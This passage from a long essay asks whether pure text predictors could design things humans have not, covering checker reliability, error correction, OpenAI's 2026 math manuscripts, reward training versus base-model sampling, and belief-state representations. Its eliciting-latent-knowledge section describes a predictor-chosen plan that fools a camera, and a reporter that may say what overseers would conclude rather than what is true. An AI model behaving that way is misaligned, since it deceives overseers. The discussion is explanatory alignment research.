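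If the model finds and fixes half of its mistakes before anything else depends on them, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of success rises from 13% to 37%. If it fixes nine in ten, the chance rises to 82%. A calculation that ignores corrections is therefore a poor guide for a model that can recognise most of its own errors, which is often easier than avoiding them.

A plain predictor's sampling loop never deletes a token, so the model can correct a mistake only later in the text. Such a correction is much more likely in a notebook than in a journal article. The Codex result also suggests that a mistake makes further mistakes more likely, because it is evidence of a careless author.

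Models trained to reason at length do correct themselves. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, reliably counts letters. In the sample they print, R1 leaves out an E when spelling the word but still counts the single D correctly, so some errors don't affect the answer. In July 2025, an OpenAI model worked for hours without tools and solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*. Three former medallists graded the proofs for the company. An uncorrected error rate of 1% per step would have ruined most proofs of that length. However, these models had been trained on rewards, so their results show that a network can learn to correct itself but are little evidence of how often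 a base model would.

### Good answers that the model does not write

Codex could write better code than it produced after a buggy prompt. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a different prompt, or a small amount of further training, gets it to do the task, and Codex wrote better code after clean examples. The buggy prompt led it to predict a worse programmer, though Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the unusual input may simply have confused the model.

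TruthfulQA may be a second example, but the evidence is weaker. Changing the prompt greatly affected how often the largest GPT-3 avoided falsehoods, but had no significant effect on how often its answers were both true and informative. With the most truthful prompt, only 21% of answers were both. So the more truthful prompts seem mainly to have produced more answers like "no comment". Lin and colleagues also warned that researchers had no systematic way to tell whether a model "really" knows something that it does not write.

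Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is correct. So the network at least sometimes carries information about the truth of a statement that a reader could not get from the text. If researchers could read that information reliably, a predictor would be far more useful on problems where its written answers can't be trusted.

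### How good does the checker have to be?

Suppose one completion in 10,000 is a working design, and a checker accepts every working design but also lets through 1% of the others. Out of a million completions, the checker accepts the 100 that work and 9,999 that don't, so only about 1% of the accepted designs work.

| Wrong designs the checker lets through | Right designs accepted | Wrong designs accepted | Share of accepted designs that are right |
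|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 99% |

An expert who spots 99% of bad designs would be nearly useless here, because working designs are so rare that most of the designs the expert accepted would still be bad. Drawing more samples would not help, since wrong acceptances would grow in proportion to right ones. Three experts who each miss 1% of bad designs would together miss only one in a million if their mistakes were independent, but three engineers who learned from the same textbooks would probably miss many of the same faults. The alternative is to improve the predictor. If one in ten of its designs worked, about 92% of the designs accepted by the original expert would be right.

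Experiments on code show how much a reliable checker helps. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on short, self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of them, so anyone with reliable tests could double the success rate by testing each attempt in turn. When the researchers instead chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, without running the tests, they solved 44.5%. The model's probabilities were therefore a poor guide to which attempts were correct.

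Tests can also be too weak. The paper prints eight attempts at a function that should return one value if a number is prime and another if it is not. All eight are wrong, but the sixth gives the right answer on both examples in the problem, so a user who checked only those would accept it. It tries to divide the number by every integer from 2 upwards, which works for ordinary cases but wrongly treats 1 as prime.

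### Machine-checked proofs and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has the best checkers. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a program verifies that each step follows from the earlier ones. Unless that program has a bug, it rejects invalid proofs. A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem means the same thing as the ordinary-language version, since Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

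In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that the average selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had Lean versions.

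The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected fourteen others. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if someone had formalised it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a *Scientific American* account in which experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

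Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the more than half that had no Lean proof. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge the published results. If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of them. If 9% of the model's attempts were also correct, and a reviewer let through 1% of the wrong proofs, about 91% of the proofs the reviewer accepted would be right. The real share of correct attempts could be quite different, because OpenAI published only what it considered significant.

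Human checking is slow even for people who know the field. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that another mathematician, Melissa Lee, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the answer that it was a serious hallucination. The two models' outputs conflict, and a reader still needs an expert or a formal proof to decide which is right.

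Confidence was also a poor substitute for checking in an earlier trial. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems that experts had set for a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that specialists found a mistake in one attempt OpenAI had been confident about, and that after their feedback OpenAI thought at least five were likely correct.

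Formally checking a proof can take much less time than finding it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI reported that its disputed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to develop and 17 to formalise and verify. The company had released ten other results in August 2026, all with Lean proofs. However, Lean does not check whether an idea is new. Scientific American reported that the key step of one August result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

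The model behind the manuscripts was presumably far from a plain text predictor. The lesson about checkers still applies to plain text predictors, because a formal proof is equally convincing whether a base model, a reward-trained model or a person wrote it.

### Designs that show their faults in use

No tool can check a fusion reactor design the way Lean checks a proof. Engineers can simulate parts of a design, but a simulation is only as accurate as the physics and measurements that go into it. Some faults take a long time to appear. A wall material that becomes brittle after five years of neutron bombardment would pass every test in its first month. Other faults depend on what people do with the design, like the bomb in Wentworth's story, and testing whether the generator produces power would not reveal them.

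*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) describes a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in May 2025, where fourteen teams spent a day using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on fusion and fission problems. The models were good at summarising literature, planning experiments and outlining how different simulations could fit together. A team looking for materials that could survive inside a fusion reactor got a sensible ranking of five known candidates but no new alloy. Other teams found incorrect parameter values and citations, and no team finished the day with code ready for real use. The teams had only one day, and newer models may well do better. But the specialists caught the errors because they already knew roughly what the right values were, and they would know much less about a truly new design.

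Automatic checkers are not yet good enough to rely on alone. *HalluScan* (2026) compared six methods of detecting false statements in model output by their AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5. The second-best method scored 0.638, and another scored 0.527. A method that checks whether one text supports another often gave high marks to fluent but false text. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models used as judges tend to favour long answers and often miss subtle factual mistakes.

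Models may be more useful for pointing out possible errors to human checkers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), raters comparing critiques of code with known bugs preferred those by a model called CriticGPT to those by people 62.8% of the time. Pointing to a specific bug is helpful because the reader can then check the code. An objection that a plasma will become unstable in a machine nobody has built is harder to check.

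### Selecting what looks right

Choosing completions by how good they look also favours hidden faults over obvious ones. Suppose a predictor writes 10,000 reactor designs and a reviewer picks the most convincing one. The reviewer discards designs with obvious faults, which leaves good designs and designs with well-hidden faults. If good designs are rare enough, the chosen one probably has a hidden fault, even if the predictor never tried to deceive anyone.

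Christiano and colleagues illustrate this problem with a vault whose camera a thief blocks with a screen. Suppose the owners use a predictor to compare plans for protecting the diamond inside, and choose the plan with the best predicted video. They may choose one in which the diamond disappears and the video still looks fine. To predict the video, though, the network may have had to represent the thief, the screen and the missing diamond. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the information the owners need out of the network.

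The obvious approach is to train a second model, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the training answers for cases they can judge. The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents about the vault, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Both methods give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training data can't show which one the reporter learned. They give different answers when the video fools people, and the owners built the reporter for those cases.

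More data of the same kind does not fix this, because all of it comes from cases that people can judge. Christiano and colleagues considered several training strategies meant to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, and found a possible way for each to fail. These were worst-case arguments, so they don't show that an ordinary network would learn the wrong reporter. The evidence that internal activity predicts correct answers is encouraging, but it comes from questions whose answers the researchers already knew.

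For a fusion design, the equivalent question would be whether the walls will last. A reporter trained on existing reactors might state what the network represents about the metal, or it might predict what a panel of engineers would say after reading the plans. If the engineers are right about every reactor in the training set, nobody can tell which of these the reporter is doing until a wall fails.

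## Can a predictor of human text solve what humans have not solved?

A perfect checker for fusion designs would not help if all the predictor's completions were wrong. One reason they might be is that a text predictor has only people to learn from. On this view, the writers it simulates can be at most about as clever as the cleverest people in the training text. The network might represent more physics than any physicist knows, but it would never write that physics down, because nobody in the training text would have written it. A prompt such as "A solution to the alignment problem:" would get a human-quality attempt however large the model became.

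### Predicting an author can be harder than being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting human text can require abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. A predictor has to factor each product, while whoever made the list only had to multiply. His other example is a list of hashes, each followed by the phrase that produced it. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that nobody can practically turn back into the text. Anyone can make such a list by hashing phrases, but predicting a phrase from its hash means breaking the function.

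Ordinary writing has milder versions of the same difficulty. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that its authors may not have been able to foresee. People spend days on passages that the network has to predict with limited computation per token. Predicting someone's mistakes is also harder than making them. Yudkowsky compared the predictor to an actress who guesses which errors somebody will make and performs them, without being prone to them herself.

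Log loss rewards such abilities, but sometimes very little. There are roughly $8 \times 10^{47}$ fifty-digit primes, so a network that can't factor the product of two of them will have a total loss of about 110 on the digits of the first prime. A network that can factor it will have a loss near zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training text of ten trillion tokens contains a thousand such lines. Learning to factor would lower the average loss by about 0.00000001 per token. An improvement of 0.001 per token on ordinary prose would be about 90,000 times as large. A partly learned factoring method may also predict no better than none, in which case training would have no gradual path to the full method.

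A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar objection. The commenter argued that you can learn very little about what a system will do from what its loss function rewards, since brains and networks both have limited resources and have to use them where they help most. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, for example, but that isn't evidence that they can. The commenter added that brains also work partly by predicting their sensory input, which would be just as hard as predicting the internet if a brain had to do it perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the argument that training on human text can't produce abilities humans lack. The commenter agreed that this argument was wrong.

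Another comment showed that a hard training task need not produce a useful skill. Writing valid lines of hashes and phrases is easier than predicting them, because a simple program can choose a phrase, compute its hash, and print the hash first. Log loss penalises a network for doing this. The next characters in training come from the hash of someone else's phrase, so a network that chose its own phrase would confidently predict the wrong ones. It does better by giving every possible character an equal chance. When the trained network generates text, it therefore prints a meaningless hash followed by an unrelated phrase.

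Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that a predictor can't exceed human ability, but it doesn't show that training will find any particular superhuman skill. Even if training did find one, the skill might not show up in the output. In both puzzles the writer already had the answer, so a more capable predictor would print it. But nobody knows how to build a practical fusion generator. The text under the heading "Our design" would describe some author's best idea, and an accurate prediction of that text would be no better than the idea.

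Predicting results may be more promising. If a model had learned enough physics to predict measurements better than physicists can, a user could describe a reactor in the style of a paper's methods section and have the model continue with the results. An accurate continuation would depend much more on how the reactor behaves than on how clever the author is. People would still have to supply designs to try.

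### Averaging out mistakes at chess

Chess allows a cleaner test, because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of games from the site Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. No model received the rules, the position of the pieces or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the engine Stockfish at three difficulty levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

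The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the software pick the most likely token nearly every time. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on.

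Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a kind of majority vote. Suppose that in one position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of four bad moves, each 15% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies also plays the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it plays the best move every time, so it does better than any player it learned from. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its sources, since its expected score is the average of theirs.

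Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimates, it raised the weakest model's average chance of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions it added more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

Voting helps less when the voters make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles an erratic player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble an erratic player rated 2000. They found that moves varied less in the higher-rated dataset, which supports this, though three models are weak evidence of a pattern.

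Choosing the most common answer can't supply an invention that no author has proposed. If 60% of chess players make the same natural-looking blunder, a model at low temperature makes it every time. If nobody in the training text knows how to build a practical fusion generator, the model gives the most popular wrong design. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their result offers no evidence that a model could produce solutions beyond those of a human expert.

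A model could go further by combining what different people know. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert is good in some positions and random in the others, a model at low temperature can beat all of them. By analogy, a model might write a long proof in which somebody knows each step but nobody has put the steps together. The chess models already had to do a little of this, because after about sixteen moves most games reach a position found nowhere else in the data. But Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the model faces the same kinds of positions in testing as in training, and they acknowledge that composition and reasoning would require dropping this assumption.

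### What many attempts show about base models

Solving mathematical problems involves more composition, and models have become far better at it since 2021. Much of the improvement came with reward training on problems whose answers a program could check. If this training taught models to reason, the proposal to use a pure predictor would lose most of its appeal. If it mainly made them use abilities they already had, a base model might do nearly as well with enough attempts.

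Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models and their reward-trained versions up to hundreds of attempts at each problem, and in some cases more. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, using the same prompts before and after training. The reward-trained models did better on the first attempt, but with more attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematical benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points after 128 attempts.

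Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition:

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved after reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Lucky guesses account for some of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model rarely solved. On the 2024 AIME, the base model reasoned validly at least once on five of the six problems they could judge. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a model is very unlikely to pass a full set of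 tests by luck. However, those experiments started from models that already had some post-training.

Reward training seems to have made good answers more frequent but less varied. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training can commit the model to one approach and remove others that would sometimes have worked.

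These results are encouraging for using pure predictors, at least on school and university problems, but it is less clear what they show about predictors of *human* text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports that the Qwen3 base model often began by continuing the formatting of a chat, which suggests that its training text already included dialogues with assistants. Some of its reasoning may therefore come from earlier post-trained models.

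### When reward training builds something new

The opposing case is that most reward training stops too soon. ProRL, a method Nvidia researchers published in 2025, continues for much longer and takes steps to keep the model trying different approaches. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the ProRL researchers claim that prolonged training can let a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

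Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the released ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash* (2025). They gave each model about 1,000 to 16,000 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Out of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the starting model's first-attempt accuracy was 12% and an earlier ProRL model's was 96%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the earlier ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts shown.

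A question that a model solves only once in several thousand attempts could count as solved or unsolved by chance, so the 48 gains don't prove that the model learned 48 new things. The larger number of losses is harder to explain by chance. The starting model was also not a pure predictor of human text, because its developers had trained it on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reward-trained model.

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided that problem by training a small network from scratch on an artificial language, so they knew everything it had learned from. The network learned to rewrite strings of letters by simple rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The researchers then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter, but not for the steps in between. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens available, so the network needed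 shortcuts.

The base network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 attempts and none of the 32 hardest. After reward training, it could solve many of the hard problems within 16 attempts. The researchers knew the rules, so they could check every step, and they found that the network had learned valid shortcuts absent from its earlier training. For example, it would replace "bae" with "a" in one step, combining the two rules above. They got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits, though that is also a narrow task with exact rules.

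This is the best evidence that reward training can create procedures rather than just select them. The new procedures are modest, though, because each shortcut combines steps the network could already perform. The training included problems that the network could sometimes solve, and rewards on those helped it build methods for the rest. When a model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods failed on a path-finding task where the base model never found a correct path, though all four worked on a version where the base model succeeded about 20% of the time.

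Besides reward training, training on worked solutions can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to predict a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues compared training on worked solutions with reward training, using the same starting model and problems. Training on worked solutions maintained or increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reward training reduced it on four. Training on worked solutions is still training for prediction, so a predictor can improve a good deal when its training text contains better reasoning, but a person or another system must first produce that reasoning.

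### Getting more from a base model by sampling

Hundreds of attempts help only if you have a good way to check them. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get one good answer from a base model without a checker or further training. Their method samples whole answers in proportion to $p(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}$, where $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability the model gives to the complete sequence of tokens $\mathbf{x}$, and they used $\alpha = 4$.

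Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose one possible answer opens with A and has a probability of 40%, while three others open with B and have probabilities of 20% each. At a temperature of 1/4, the software compares the total probabilities of the two openings, 40% and 60%, so it picks A only about 16% of the time. With the same sharpening, Karan and Du's method compares complete answers, so it picks A about 84% of the time. In a proof, this would favour an opening that leads to one convincing argument over an opening that leads to several doubtful ones.

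Nobody can list every possible answer, so the method approximates this choice. The software writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours the more probable text. It repeats this rewriting step ten times before starting the next block. The method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

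On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 49.6% right with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% with the new method and 78.5% after reward training. Low temperature alone accounted for most of the new method's improvement over ordinary sampling. On a set of programming problems, the new method scored 57.3% and reward training 53.7%, but that reward training had used only mathematics. The new method's largest advantage was over a Phi-3.5 model that had become worse at programming after reward training, which made it a weak baseline.

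Later work made the method more practical. *Power-SMC* (2026) reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster, and *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) improved the method by rewriting from places where the model was unsure of the next token. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested the original method on harder problems, from AIME, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and found no consistent benefit over simply choosing the most probable token each time. More answers ended in repetition or never reached a conclusion, which suggests that the most probable long answer is not always a good one.

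The same study tested what the base model lacked by combining it with its reward-trained version. At each step, software compared the two models' top-ranked tokens. If they differed, it used the reward-trained model's token; otherwise it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the reward-trained model, but first-attempt accuracy rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the reward-trained model's 19.3%.

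Prompting alone produced some of this improvement. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the reward-trained model usually did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The word may condition the model to predict the text of someone carefully attempting a problem. Forcing the word "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the pauses in which the trained model reconsidered its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%. A pause helps when something needs checking, and the base model was worse at predicting where that was. These detailed tests used one small model, so larger base models may need less help.

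### The mathematics results of 2026

The strongest results of 2026 on research mathematics came from post-trained models that reason at length and often use tools. This was true on both FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, and the FrontierMath set based on problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. These models begin as text predictors, so learning from human writing doesn't prevent a network from later doing mathematics that no person has done.

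It would be a mistake to credit the base models with these results. The experiments that found base models catching up used small models, problems with known solutions, and hundreds or thousands of attempts. A research proof can need many more good decisions in a row. If a model's chance of success on one attempt is $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a reward-trained model proves a theorem once in ten attempts and its base model once in 100,000. The base model then has a 63% chance of finding a proof in 100,000 attempts. If Lean checks the proofs, the difference is mostly that the base model needs more computation. If the checker is a reviewer who accepts one wrong proof in a thousand, the base model's single correct proof would be accepted along with about a hundred wrong ones, while the reward-trained model's would usually be the only one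 accepted. Checks on a reactor design are even less reliable, so the base model could be useless for that task even if it was capable of producing the right answer.

### How much of the work is prediction?

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a different reason to think of modern systems as mainly predictors. He compares a language model to a forklift, which has no aims of its own but lets an ordinary person lift more than a champion weightlifter. Post-training may turn the model into a chatbot or an agent, but developers spend the vast majority of the computation on teaching it to continue text (99.9% for GPT-3.5, by his estimate). He infers that most of the system's intelligence comes from the part that isn't an agent.

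That share is still about right for academic experiments. When Yue and colleagues compared methods of reward training, each step used 128 problems, with eight answers per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per answer, for a maximum of about 8.4 million tokens. A thousand such steps would total less than 1/2,000 of the 18 trillion tokens that Qwen2.5's developers reported using to train it to predict text.

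Prediction no longer takes up nearly all of the training computation for every commercial model. In 2025, DeepSeek reported using more than 10% as much computation to post-train its V3.2 model as it had used for the original training, and xAI described the reward training of Grok 4 as being "at pretraining scale". Other models have since overtaken both, but the companies' own accounts imply that prediction took roughly 90% of the training computation for V3.2 and perhaps half for Grok 4.

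The share of computation is a poor guide to whether the finished system is a tool. In the AIME experiment, replacing 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the base model's accuracy, and a similarly small intervention could change what a model's abilities are used for. Barak does not claim otherwise. He expects people to build agents on top of predictors, and thinks that if many agents use the same predictor, a world of competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, though not necessarily safer.

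## Does predicting an agent require modelling it?

Barak compares a text predictor to a forklift, which has no aims, but people with aims wrote most of the text that a predictor learns from. A sales letter and a chess move both depend on what somebody wanted, so predicting them well presumably requires estimating what that person wanted. If it also required a working copy of the person's reasoning, training a good enough predictor would create agents inside it, whether or not anyone intended to.

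Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes how goals get into text. Writers have beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be. From these they form an intention to communicate something, and the intention produces the words. A language model receives only the words. The argument from prediction to modelling then runs as follows:

1. People write much of the training text in order to achieve something.
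2. What they write next depends on their goals and beliefs, even given everything they have written so far.
3. So the best prediction of the next token depends on how probable the earlier text makes each possible goal.
4. A network that predicts well enough must therefore contain something that varies with those probabilities.
5. That something is a model of the author.

If $g$ is a possible goal, the third step is

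$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_g P(\text{next} \mid g, \text{text})\,P(g \mid \text{text})$$

This is the earlier equation for conditioning, with goals as the hidden states. The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth holds for a perfect predictor, except that the predictor can ignore differences between goals that never affect the text. The fifth depends on what counts as a model, and a very simple agent is enough to show the difficulty.

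### A walker with a goal

Suppose someone is walking along a straight street towards either the left end or the right end, and the two are equally likely. Each step goes towards the goal with a probability of 90% and away from it with a probability of 10%. The first two steps go left. That had a probability of 0.81 if the goal is on the left and 0.01 if it is on the right, so

$$P(\text{goal is left}) = \frac{0.81}{0.81 + 0.01} \approx 98.8\%$$

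$$P(\text{next step is left}) \approx 0.988 \times 0.9 + 0.012 \times 0.1 \approx 89\%$$

The best predictor has to track the evidence about the walker's goal, but it needs only one number to do so. Each step left multiplies the odds of a left-hand goal by nine, and each step right divides them by nine. If the walker has taken $d$ more steps left than right, the odds are $9^d$ to 1, whatever the order of the steps. A program with one counter and a short table of probabilities would predict the walker as well as any predictor could, and a programmer could write it without using the idea of a goal.

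The counter *tracks* the goal, because its value changes with the evidence and its predictions change accordingly. It is less clear whether it *represents* the goal. One test is whether the network can use the same internal quantity for other predictions that depend on the goal. Suppose roadworks close the left end of the street, and people heading there now turn down an alley. A network that stored the goal separately from the steps could combine it with the news about the roadworks to predict the turn. The bare count would still predict a step left with a probability of 89%.

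*Simulating* the walker's reasoning would also mean reproducing how the walker chose the goal. The walker may have chosen the left end after comparing two cafés and remembering an argument with a waiter. Once the goal is fixed, this reasoning doesn't affect the steps, so the predictor doesn't need to reproduce it. But if someone wanted a prediction before the first step, a predictor with information about the cafés and the waiter might do best by making roughly the same comparison as the walker.

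None of this means the counter has the walker's goal. It accurately assigns an 11% probability to a step right, but that doesn't help anyone reach the left end. It would predict a walker with the opposite goal equally well.

### What a perfect predictor has to remember

The walker's count is a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Any perfect predictor needs one, because if two histories imply different probabilities for anything that comes later, a predictor that treats them as the same will eventually get some probabilities wrong. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, take this result from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed for chaotic systems.

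The summary has to include information that doesn't help predict the next token but is needed for later ones. For example, a stream might start with two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor that no longer stores the first bit can't predict the third.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward only its internal state, so it has to keep the summary in that state. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens, so in principle they could work out what they need when they need it. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesize, rather than prove, that a transformer also keeps the summary in its internal activity.

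The result also doesn't establish what the summary describes. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many different hidden mechanisms could generate the same stream of tokens. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beliefs in feedback* that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents responding to each other. Their "agents" are automata, machines that take an input, change state at random according to fixed rules, and give an output, so even the daily weather in London and Paris could be described as two agents. Optimal prediction therefore requires a network to distinguish certain histories, but doesn't require it to do so by representing people with goals.

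### Looking for the summary inside networks

Shai and colleagues looked for the summary in small transformers. They generated the training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few hidden states and give out a token at each move. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the state can still keep a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is called a belief state. If $\eta$ is the current belief state and the next token is $x$, the new belief state is

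$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state while producing $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. For the walker, a step left multiplies the probabilities of the two goals by 0.9 and 0.1 before rescaling.

One of the processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. Its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum) to recover the belief state from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer. The probe reproduced the fractal, which appeared gradually over training and collapsed to a point when the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input.

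The stream of two random bits and their comparison was a harder test, because many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched those between the true belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched those between next-token predictions (0.31). The network had kept information that was useful for predicting later tokens but not the next one. Here no single layer contained the whole pattern, so the probe had to read all the layers together.

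These systems were tiny, with at most five hidden states. Training tends to produce the linear pattern, but the task doesn't require it, since somebody has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same pattern in recurrent networks, so it doesn't seem to depend on one kind of architecture. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state to be too large for the network, which would have to compress it, and nobody knows what information would be lost.

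Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar patterns in six ordinary language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model and did no further training. They used 40 such processes, 30 of them new, so most were probably absent from the models' training data. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

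The predictions did not require anything so elaborate, since for each family of processes Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues say that a short-memory heuristic could explain that accuracy. Their better evidence comes from interventions. When they wrote an unrelated belief state into the part of the network that the probes had identified, predictions got much worse, but writing in the correct state left predictions about as good as before. For most combinations of model and process, a predictor fitted to the network's internal activity also predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did, so these networks contained information that their output did not fully use.

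### Authors and chess players

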